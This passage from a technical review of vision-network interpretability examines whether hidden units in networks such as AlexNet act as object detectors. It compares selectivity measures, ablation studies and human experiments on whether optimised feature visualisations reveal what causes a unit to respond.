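or 0.8%. Chance alone would therefore pass about two of the 256 conv5 channels, compared with the 11 that passed. Most of the 11 are probably real cases of recognition, especially as people tended to give them the same name. Errors in the other direction are more common. If 80% of all people would see an object in a unit's images, the unit has only a 74% chance of getting four "yes" answers out of five. If 60% would see one, it has a 34% chance. The wording matters too: the paper's table of results has "at least 80%", while its description of the method has "over 80%", which with five raters would mean all five.

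The rule doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. At least four fifths of the "yes" answers for conv5 went to channels that failed, because even if every rater had said "yes" to all 11 passing channels, those answers would make up only a fifth of the total. For a typical conv5 channel, then, about one person in five saw an object. Some of those people may have noticed something real that the rest missed, and others may have been reading a shape into a vague picture.

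Gale and colleagues showed no photographs in this task, so we can't tell whether people failed to see objects because of the optimised images or because the units don't respond to objects. Asking a second group of raters the same question about each unit's top 100 photographs, and applying the same rule, would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Measuring selectivity with photographs

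To measure selectivity, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 neurons in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. They compared several measures that earlier researchers had used to support different conclusions.

Most of the measures treat the unit as a detector. We choose a category A and a threshold, and say that the unit "detects" A in any photograph whose activation exceeds the threshold. Photographs of A above the threshold are hits and those below it are misses. Photographs of other things above the threshold are false alarms, and those below it are correct rejections. The main measures are:

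- **Precision** is hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of photographs above the threshold that show A. Gale and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly 60 photographs exceed it, and choose the category that gives the highest score.
- **Class-conditional mean selectivity** is (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A), where μ_A is the unit's average activation for photographs of A and μ_¬A its average for all others. It needs no threshold. A score of 0 means that the averages are equal, and 1 means that only photographs of A activate the unit.
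- **Recall** is hits / (hits + misses), the share of photographs of A that exceed the threshold. For recall at perfect precision, the threshold is the highest activation that any photograph of something else produces, so there are no false alarms.
- **Informedness** is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of other photographs that fall below the threshold. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Maximum informedness is the best score over all categories and thresholds.

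The index in the last row of the table above is class-conditional mean selectivity, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues adapted from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

The measures gave very different results for the same network. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class-conditional selectivity above .9, but only 14 had a precision above .9. The highest recall at perfect precision of any neuron was .08, for fc7.255, which responds to Monarch butterflies. Its precision was .97, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

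### The Monarch butterfly unit

Another Monarch unit, fc6.1199, is the paper's main example. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, so its precision is .98. Someone who looked only at these photographs would reasonably call it a Monarch detector.

The set contains 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. If the threshold admits only the 60 photographs that activate the neuron most, 59 of them are Monarchs, so recall is 59/1,241, or about .05. Because one of the 60 shows something else, recall at perfect precision can't be higher than that. The neuron's activation for Monarchs averages 39 and reaches 95, but it is zero for 72 of them.

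The neuron's class-conditional selectivity is .92. Its average output is 39.2 for Monarchs, so its average for everything else must be about 1.6. That average is low largely because the neuron outputs zero for nearly 600,000 of the photographs. In a layer where most neurons output zero most of the time, a neuron can easily score high on this measure. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one Monarch in ten, 10 for one other photograph in 250, and zero otherwise. Its averages are 1 and 0.04, so its selectivity is 0.96/1.04, which is also .92. Yet it misses 90% of the Monarchs, and its false alarms outnumber its hits by more than 20 to 1.

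Lowering the threshold for fc6.1199 catches more butterflies but also lets in other photographs. The threshold that best balances the two gives an informedness of .82. Gale and colleagues report a false alarm rate above 99% at this threshold, which must be the share of photographs above the threshold that don't show Monarchs. The term usually means the share of non-butterflies that exceed the threshold, or 1 − specificity, but here that share can be no more than 18%. Recall is at most 1, so an informedness of .82 requires a specificity of at least .82.

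Even with this meaning, 99% is slightly too high for the paper's other numbers. Because 72 of the Monarchs have an activation of zero, recall can't exceed .942. At most 12.2% of the 720,295 other photographs, about 88,000, can then exceed the threshold, along with 1,169 Monarchs, which makes the other photographs 98.7% of those above it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because nearly everything above the threshold is still something other than a Monarch.

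How bad this is depends on how rare Monarchs are, and they appear in only 1 in 581 of the photographs. For most of the photographs above its threshold to show Monarchs, a neuron that detected 90% of them would have to let through fewer than 1 in 645 of the other photographs. Few single units in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories could be expected to do that. A photograph above fc6.1199's threshold is still more than seven times as likely to show a Monarch as one chosen at random, and later layers can combine this neuron's output with that of thousands of others.

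Recall at perfect precision is harsh in a different way, because a single photograph determines it. If a picture labelled "daisy" showed a Monarch on the flower and activated the neuron more than any other picture, the neuron would score zero, however well it responded to butterflies. Gale and colleagues partly allowed for this by also reporting recall at 95% precision, which tolerates a few such cases, but this was low too.

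They concluded that an interpretable image does not mean a unit is highly selective. Their results support this. People recognised objects in the images of about 74 hidden units, but no hidden unit that the researchers measured came close to separating one category from the rest. Units with recognisable images might still be more selective on average than the others, and comparing the two groups' informedness would show whether they are.

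### Ratings of photographs

The idea that hidden units are object detectors came largely from studies that showed people photographs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks similar in design to AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw the 60 photographs that most activated a unit, cut down to the regions responsible for the activation. They named a common theme, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. Each set included three pictures that the unit responded to very weakly, and workers could submit their answers only if they marked these as not fitting.

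In this study, precision was the share of the 60 pictures that fitted the worker's theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. A theme could be anything, including "blue" or "vertical lines", and the researchers called a unit an "object detector" if its theme was an object. Gale and colleagues replaced the workers' themes with ImageNet's labels. A unit that responds to wheels could have perfect precision under the workers' themes but low precision under ImageNet's labels, because its top photographs would be spread over cars, bicycles and tractors.

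Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they found the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed, and highlighted the regions above it. They then compared these regions with the marked area for each concept, using

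IoU = area in both / area in either

which stands for "intersection over union". A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds .04.

This is a lenient standard. If the highlighted regions and the marked areas have the same total size, an IoU of .04 means that they overlap by less than 8%. To check that the labels weren't an accident of the threshold, Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the activations of all 256 conv5 channels without losing any information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore makes single channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer's activity do. Since the mixed version can support exactly the same classifications, they also concluded that a network doesn't need interpretable channels to perform well.

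Human raters checked the method's labels for AlexNet trained on Places. For each channel, they saw 15 photographs with the most activating patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In conv5, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 channels (76%), and these channels counted as interpretable. A second group of raters accepted 91% of those descriptions and 71% of the labels that the automatic method had given the same channels.

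This study and the one by Gale and colleagues differ in several ways besides the use of photographs, so the gap between this 76% and the 4.3% that Gale and colleagues found for conv5 does not establish that photographs make units far easier to recognise.

Gale and colleagues asked raters whether they saw "an object, an animal or a place", whereas *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also counts channels that detect textures, materials and colours. It divides the 194 channels into 114 for objects, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 23 for textures, 8 for materials and 12 for colours. The 43 texture, material and colour channels would have required a "no" from the raters. If only objects and scenes are counted, since they come closest to the raters' question, the share of channels that count as detectors drops from 76% to 53%.

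The standard for success was different too. For each channel, three people wrote a phrase and rated their confidence in it. The researchers used the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three disagreed, and other raters only had to accept it. People can more easily agree that patches show "lamps" after reading the word than notice the lamps unprompted. A channel could also pass even if the first three people had all seen different things. Gale and colleagues, by contrast, required at least four out of five people to find an object for themselves.

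Finally, the networks had learned different tasks. Detecting objects can help a network classify scenes, and the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues found more object units in the Places network than in the ImageNet one. Because so much else differed, the gap between 76% and 4.3% doesn't measure how much the choice of images matters. Borowski and colleagues later compared the two kinds of image fairly, using the same units and the same task for both, but they asked people to predict activations rather than name objects.

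Gale and colleagues also tested *Network Dissection*'s labels directly. For three networks, including VGG-16, they took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" and measured its response to ImageNet's school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

| Network | Trained on | Average for buses | Average for others | Class-conditional selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | .52 | 0 |
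| GoogLeNet | Places | 41.0 | 11.8 | .55 | .27 |
| VGG-16 | Places | 157.6 | 15.2 | .82 | .53 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, but the best "bus" unit in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses among its 60 most activating photographs. A unit can therefore rank high for overlap with a concept and still detect it very poorly. The test covered only three units and one concept, chosen because ImageNet has categories for it, so it is better evidence that the labels can mislead than of how often they do.

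### "Detectors" and "grandmother cells"

Whether any of these units is an object detector depends partly on how the term is defined, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge when they call it "a terminological point". At one extreme, a detector would have to separate its category perfectly from everything else. They also suggest a more moderate standard, which requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. They consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low for a unit to be called an object detector.

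The published figures don't quite settle whether fc6.1199 meets the moderate standard. At the top-60 threshold, the neuron has almost no false alarms but misses 95% of the Monarchs. At the threshold for maximum informedness, it detects most of the Monarchs, but other photographs far outnumber them. The relevant threshold lies in between, at the activation that half of the Monarchs exceed. The neuron meets the standard if fewer than about 620 other photographs also exceed that activation.

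Other researchers have kept the term but used a looser standard. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 as an airplane detector. The network had learned to classify scenes without any airplane labels. On ImageNet, a simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so the unit's informedness is 2 × .856 − 1, or about .71.

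By that measure, the "airplane detector" is less selective than fc6.1199, which Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector. The comparison is rough, because only AlexNet was tested on photographs it had been trained on. But it suggests that the two groups disagree more about what counts as a detector than about how units behave. Bau and colleagues were impressed that a unit could tell airplanes from other things so well without any training on airplane labels, whereas Gale and colleagues were asking whether one unit could recognise an object on its own.

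They asked because neuroscientists have long argued about whether the brain has "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one person or thing, such as their owner's grandmother, and nothing else. The opposing view is that the brain represents each thing by a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) compares the grandmother cell hypothesis with attempts to assign meanings to hidden units, because both link an abstract concept to a particular neuron.

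Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote the AlexNet study, had earlier found units of this kind in small recurrent networks that modelled human short-term memory for words. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep a record of what came before. Some units in these models were perfectly selective for a letter or a word, meaning that every input containing it activated the unit more than any input without it. Such units appeared when the network had to remember several words in order, but not when it learned words or letters one at a time.

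Bowers and colleagues attributed the difference to the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose a network has four neurons and represents "cat" as 1100, "dog" as 0011, "cow" as 1010 and "pig" as 0101. If it has to represent "cat" and "dog" at the same time, the combined pattern is 1111. But "cow" and "pig" together also give 1111, so the pattern doesn't identify which pair is stored. Giving each word its own neuron removes the ambiguity. A network that only handles one word at a time can use overlapping patterns safely because it never has to combine them.

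AlexNet classifies one photograph at a time, so this theory predicts that it needs no grandmother cells, and Gale and colleagues found none. That is consistent with the theory but isn't a strong test of it because, as they point out, the recurrent networks were tiny by comparison, and the difference in selectivity could come from size. They also mention reports of very selective units in networks that generate images, where the superposition problem doesn't arise, and suggest applying the same measures to those units.

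### Whether selective units matter to the network

Selectivity is one reason to think a unit is important, but researchers can test importance more directly by removing, or ablating, the unit, which usually means fixing its output at zero. Morcos and colleagues did this in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for small photographs in ten categories, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured how much worse each network performed without each unit, and compared this drop with the unit's class-conditional selectivity.

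Selective units were no more important than the rest. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only .095. In the ten-category network it was −.428, so removing selective channels did less harm on average, though the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In ResNet, removing highly selective channels had no more effect than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which study highly selective units, or compute the best input for a single unit, "may be misleading".

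If they are right, a gallery of striking optimised images could misrepresent how a network works. But this conclusion goes beyond their data, as they partly acknowledge. They measured selectivity for the network's output categories, not for features such as curves or fur. A channel that responds to fur has low class selectivity, because many animals have fur, yet its optimised images might be easy to recognise and the network might depend on it heavily.

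Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, they removed a conv5 channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 categories, those two losses come to only 0.1 points, so a unit can be vital for a few categories and barely affect overall accuracy.

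Over all the units, they confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy but a good guide to the loss in the category that each unit's removal hurt most. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some category by over ten points. These worst cases probably overstate the typical effect a little, since the largest of 365 changes partly reflects chance. But the affected categories made sense. For example, removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

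Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in VGG-16 in 2020. They tested how well the network could tell each type of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. The network scored 81.4% for ski resorts. The four most important of the last convolutional layer's 512 channels for this task respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them reduced the score to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%, while keeping only those 20 left it at 77.7%. They also found that channels which were important for many types of scene tended to match a concept more closely. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' findings, because a channel that detects trees well helps with parks, forests and ski resorts, so it can match the concept "tree" well and still have low selectivity for any one scene.

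Gale and colleagues accept the evidence from ablation but interpret it more cautiously. In their view, units like fc6.1199 respond to some unknown feature that is more common in one category than in others. Removing such a unit would impair recognition of that category most, even if the unit alone is too unreliable to detect the category.

Ablation has its own limits. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that several units may carry the same information, in which case removing one of them does little harm even if the information is essential. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed selective units in order to learn. To find out, they trained networks with an extra term in the error that the training algorithm reduces:

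error = classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Penalising selectivity made a ResNet trained on a reduced version of ImageNet over 2 percentage points more accurate. In a network for ten categories of small photographs, penalties cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Category selectivity in individual hidden units therefore seems largely unnecessary for good performance, at least in networks of this size. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first passes through the training photographs.

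Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier version of Gale and colleagues' work as part of the growing evidence that selectivity in single units matters less than people had thought. This somewhat overstates the findings, because Gale and colleagues showed that hidden units are less selective than some measures suggest, but didn't test the effect of removing any units.

More recent work has also found that measures of selectivity disagree. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. A simple index of how much more strongly a neuron responds to faces than to other things classified up to 20% of the neurons in a layer as face-selective, while none of the other three measures classified more than 3%. The ranking of the measures changed for whole channels, where a measure that accounts for how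 much the responses vary classified up to 35% as face-selective.

Lado and Dobs also ranked the channels in the last convolutional layer by how much removing them harmed face recognition. None of the measures reproduced this ranking well. The simple index came closest, with an absolute correlation of .29. Yet when the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 100 people's faces using the activations of 96 channels chosen by each measure, it did about equally well with every set. The measures differed in which channels they classed as face-selective, but each set contained enough information to recognise faces.

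## The claim that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to respond

Selectivity scores record which photographs excite a unit, but every photograph contains many things. A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs could be responding to the eyes, the whole face, the fur or the lawn behind the dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave this as a reason for computing images instead of only collecting photographs, writing in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If they are right, an optimised image provides information about a unit that its highest-scoring photographs cannot.

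### The argument and its premises

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, illustrate the argument with a dog's eye and a dog's face. (A CNN is a network with convolutional layers.) Photographs that show a dog's eye usually show the rest of the face too, so similar photographs will most strongly activate a unit that responds to eyes and one that responds to faces. According to the argument, optimisation starts from noise and adds only what raises the activation. Adding a muzzle would not raise the eye unit's activation, so its image should contain only eyes, while the face unit's image should contain faces. On this reasoning, anything that appears in an optimised image is a cause of the unit's response.

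When two features usually occur together, photographs may not show which one a unit responds to, but this is much less of a problem with a large set than a small one. Suppose a unit responds only to eyes, and 95% of the photographs that excite it also show the rest of the face. If we look at nine of them, there is a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that all nine show whole faces, in which case we would learn nothing about which feature matters. If we look at 100, the chance that all of them show whole faces falls to 0.6%, and a single photograph of eyes without the rest of the face can be enough to separate the two features.

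*Feature Visualization* describes a channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet whose optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers computed several images and required them to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The first optimised image was misleading in the way photographs are supposed to be, because it showed fur together with eyes, and an ordinary photograph helped to correct the mistake.

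Plain gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation, apart from small errors due to the step size. With an image prior, such as a penalty for looking unlike a photograph, optimisation can also add features that lower the activation. Suppose adding a muzzle lowers the activation by 1 and the weighted penalty by 3. The search maximises the activation minus the penalty, which rises by 2, so it adds the muzzle even though the unit responds less.

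Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge this problem. They arrange the methods on a scale from using no prior to picking photographs from a dataset. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations, but the images have less to do with how the network is normally used. Strong priors make the images realistic but bring back the risk of such correlations. The argument is therefore strongest for the images that people find hardest to read, and weak for the generator images that Gale and colleagues showed to their raters.

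Görgün and colleagues argue that irrelevant features, such as the grass around an animal's ears, can appear in an optimised image even without a strong prior, because maximising the activation doesn't penalise them. Their evidence comes from a photograph whose background strongly activated an earlier channel but didn't matter to the unit. This is a good reason not to copy all of a photograph's activity, but it is weaker evidence against ordinary maximisation, which tends to add grass only if grass raises the activation at least a little. In that case the grass is a cause, though perhaps a minor one.

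Minor causes are a problem in themselves, because maximisation includes them without showing how minor they are. Imagine a unit whose activation is 5e + m, where e is 1 if an eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and m is the same for a muzzle. The best image contains both and scores 6. Another unit, with activation 6em, responds only when both are present, and its best image is exactly the same. Yet the two units react very differently when we cover part of a dog's face:

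| Visible in the photograph | Activation of 5e + m | Activation of 6em |
|---|---|---|
| Eye and muzzle | 6 | 6 |
| Eye only | 5 | 0 |
| Muzzle only | 1 | 0 |

Everything in the optimised image helps cause both units' responses, but the image doesn't show that the first unit depends mainly on the eye or that the second needs the whole face.

### Alternative causes and extreme activations

A unit can also respond to any of several different things, and an optimised image may show only one of them. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in a higher layer of GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. A single search might produce a cat, and someone who saw only that image would have no reason to suspect that the channel also responds to cars.

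To find the alternatives, Olah and his co-authors computed several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them:

diversity = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of images a and b

G is a table with an entry for every pair of channels in the layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over every position, so the table records which channels are active together. The cosine is highest when two images have the same pattern of joint activity. The method revealed the cars, and for another channel it produced several kinds of ball. But the three researchers found that pushing the images to differ can also introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. An eye might appear in one of these images because it excites the unit, or only because the other images have none.

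The conclusion also assumes that what causes the highest activations causes ordinary ones too. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that knowing where a function reaches its maximum is generally not enough to describe the function. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1n² for n concentric rings, plus 4 if a wheel is visible. A photograph of a wheel with one ring scores 4.1, and the ring accounts for about 2% of the score. An image of 20 rings and no wheel scores 40. An optimised image might well consist of rings, and we would conclude that the unit responds to rings, although they contribute very little to its response to ordinary wheels.

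Some evidence suggests that real searches reach high activations in similarly unhelpful ways. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose descriptions of what a unit responds to, then turned the descriptions into pictures with an image generator. These pictures often activated the units less than those from DiffExplainer, which relies on gradients. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient methods exploiting visual artefacts that don't describe anything, but they inferred this from how the images look and didn't test it separately. The network's internal processing of such images may also differ from its processing of photographs, but that is a separate question.

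### Covering part of a photograph

The argument could fail for these reasons, but optimised images might still be useful in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes when part of a photograph is covered.

The researchers began with photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel. For each one, a program tried a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture, at every position, filling it with the average colour of the pixels it covered. The program kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square in the position that gave the lowest activation and one with it in the position that gave the highest. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, the first square would probably hide an eye, and the second might hide some lawn. Participants saw both copies and chose the one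 that a machine would "favour", with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. This wording meant they didn't need to know anything about networks.

The researchers tested 18 channels with ten photographs each. They picked the channels at random, two from each of GoogLeNet's nine modules, which are groups of layers that apply several kinds of filter side by side. Before choosing, participants saw one of five sets of reference images:

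- nine optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization* and its diversity term
- nine top natural images
- a mixture of five top natural images and four optimised ones
- nine top natural images, blurred except for a square patch where the program had found that sharp detail kept the activation highest
- no reference images.

The experiment involved 323 workers on Mechanical Turk. The results come from 50 people in each condition who passed a set of checks, including easy trials that anyone paying attention should get right. The two lead researchers also did every trial in every condition, to give a rough upper limit on human performance.

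| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Two experts correct | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 67% | 69% | 7.1 seconds |
| Natural | 67% | 73% | 6.1 seconds |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% | 7.8 seconds |
| Partly blurred | 66% | 70% | 9.0 seconds |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for optimised images and its results give 67%, a difference well within the margin of error. The only statistically significant differences were between no references and references of some kind.

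Optimised images therefore helped a little. If people got the answer from them in a share k of the trials, and otherwise did as well as those who saw no references, then k + 0.60(1 − k) = 0.67, so k is 0.175, or about one trial in six. Optimised images had no detectable advantage over photographs, although the experiment could have missed a small one. The reported margins are 4 points for optimised images and 3 for photographs, so the true difference could be as large as about 5 points in either direction.

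People could score above 50% without references because the photographs contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four strategies that use no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy whose square was further from the centre scored 49%, no better than chance. Choosing the copy that hid less of the main object scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Choosing the copy that hid the area people were less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze, scored 61%.

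The 63% for the main object is the average score of three researchers who judged which copy hid more of it. They found no clear main object in 58 of the 180 trials, so the analysis used random choices in those trials. Taking the majority choice in each trial instead gives 70%, which is higher than the crowdworkers achieved with any reference images. That comparison isn't quite fair to the crowdworkers, because pooling three judgements removes some individual errors. Still, someone could do well at this task by assuming that the main object matters, without learning anything about the channel.

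People scored similarly with optimised images and photographs, but they agreed with each other less when they saw optimised images. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.33 between people who saw photographs, 0.28 between those who saw no references and 0.14 between those who saw optimised images. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so draw more consistent information from them. If optimised images had made the cause of a unit's response obvious, the people who saw them should have agreed more than the other groups did.

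### What the occlusion result leaves open

Poor effort by the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain the result. The experts did only slightly better, and when Zimmermann and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to repeat an earlier experiment, in which people predicted responses to whole photographs, they got the same main result.

A more serious possibility is that the task can't detect a good understanding of the cause. Evidence for this comes from the partly blurred photographs, which were left sharp in the place that affected the channel most and so came close to pointing at the cause. People who saw them did no better than people who saw the same kind of photographs unblurred. Either they couldn't work out what the sharp patches had in common, or the test trials were too hard even for those who could. If such strong hints don't raise the score, we can't conclude much about optimised images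 from their failure to raise it.

Some trials were hard. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could cover an eye along with half the face, or only part of a larger pattern. In some photographs the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do worse on these. Results also varied greatly between channels. People did very well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but worse than chance on another. To check that the squares didn't disrupt the network as a whole, the researchers compared its five most likely categories before and after covering. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images, but this check is lenient because the lists can differ a good deal and still overlap.

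The experiment measured how well people could use the images, not how much information the images contain. An optimised image might show precisely what causes a unit to respond, but in a form people can't interpret, such as a texture with no familiar name. To measure the information, researchers could train a program to compare the reference images with the covered areas and test whether it predicted better from optimised images than from photographs.

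The result also applies to only one way of making optimised images. MACO images did better than this older kind in the similar test by Fel and colleagues, but that doesn't show whether they are better than photographs, because all the reference images were optimised ones, according to the account in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). With output units, people can also often guess the category and then look for the object. A fair test of the original argument would compare MACO images with photographs for the same hidden units.

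### Editing and generating images

Covering part of an image with a square can't remove a dog's fur and leave the dog. Researchers now use generative models to make more specific changes, usually to check a verbal description of a unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues had an image editor remove the object named in a description while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of two ResNet-50 units almost to zero. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such edits have this effect. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the picture, so when an activation didn't change as expected, the researchers couldn't always tell whether the description or the edit was wrong.

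Other researchers generate new images from a description of what a unit responds to. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, matched a unit's top photographs to candidate descriptions, then used a text-to-image model to generate images of each. They counted how many of these images activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs did. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top photographs had suggested both "small round whiskers" and "curly dense coat". 26% of the whisker images passed, compared with 98% of the coat images. The two features had occurred together in the photographs, and the generated images gave a reason to prefer the coat description.

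Across many units in ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the images passed, compared with 45% to 58% for descriptions from earlier methods. Much of this gap comes from selection, because Ji and colleagues discarded descriptions that scored below the initial average and then recalculated it. Without this step, the figure was 73%. They had also left out units whose highest activations didn't stand out clearly from the rest. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, applied a similar test to computer models of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Images generated from descriptions strongly activated 96% of the model neurons for area V4.

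A high pass rate shows that images fitting a description tend to excite the unit, but not that the described feature is the cause. A prompt for a curly coat probably produces a whole dog, with ears, legs and a lawn, because the image generator also learned from photographs in which these occur together. Separating the effect of the coat from that of everything else in the image would take contrasting images, such as a curly rug and a smooth-haired dog.

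Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether edited images make explanations more accurate. They studied sparse autoencoder features in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Their problem was that two features can be active in the same part of the same photographs but represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Their method changes a feature inside the network and then draws the result. A transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, h, and the edited patch is

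h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

where z is the feature's activation, w is its direction in the layer's activity, and γ sets the strength of the change. If γ is 1, nothing changes. If it is 0, the feature's contribution disappears, and if it is above 1, the contribution grows. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from such patches, then turns the edited numbers into a picture. For one feature, the top photographs showed birds with pale tails, often in flight, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its position or flight itself. Strengthening it turned the tail a brighter white.

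To measure the benefit, the researchers took 1,000 features and chose five pairs of new photographs for each. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how much they activated the feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given different kinds of evidence about the feature and predicted which photograph activated it more. The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 on two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet.

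| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edited images usually helped, but only by a point or two, and they lowered accuracy for DINOv3 on ImageNet. Adding them to both kinds of photograph improved the results in seven of the eight combinations of network and collection. Photographs that barely activate the feature helped more than edited images in all eight. The original argument for optimisation compares a computed image with a set of top photographs. These results suggest that other photographs, if chosen for contrast, can clarify much of what the top photographs leave unclear.

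The edits were also unreliable. Gu and colleagues found that the edits moved a feature's activation in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases for features of individual patches, where chance would give about 50%. For features of the whole image, which they changed by adjusting many patch features together, the figure was 87.0%. One possible reason for the low figure is that the method edits the patches where a feature is active, which may not be the patches that cause its activation, because information moves between patches in a transformer. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a test in which researchers started with a blank image and gradually restored patches of the original. Patches chosen for their estimated influence on a feature brought back its activation much better than patches chosen because the feature was active there.

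## Predicting a unit's response to photographs

If someone predicts which of two new photographs will activate a hidden unit more, we can check the answer by running both through the network. We can't mark a claim that the unit's images show a dog as right or wrong, because the unit has no label. Prediction is therefore a stricter test than recognition. People can be completely confident about what a unit's images show and still choose the wrong photograph. For example, people who saw a teapot in the images of the invented unit that responds to any curved tube might make this mistake.

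Prediction is also a more forgiving test because people don't have to name what the unit responds to. A person might see only fine diagonal lines in a unit's images and correctly choose a photograph of corduroy over one of a lake. Borowski and colleagues, who were the first to test people's predictions for hidden units, looked through the trials afterwards. They were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

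### The two-choice task

Each trial showed two new photographs, called queries, with reference images on either side. Positive references activate the channel strongly, and negative references push its activation as low as possible. Participants clicked on the query they thought would also activate the channel strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had unlimited time and saw the correct answer after every trial.

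Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much the references could help at best, so they made the choice easy. They ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which play no part in training, by the channel's average activation. The correct query always came from the top 110 and the wrong one from the bottom 20.

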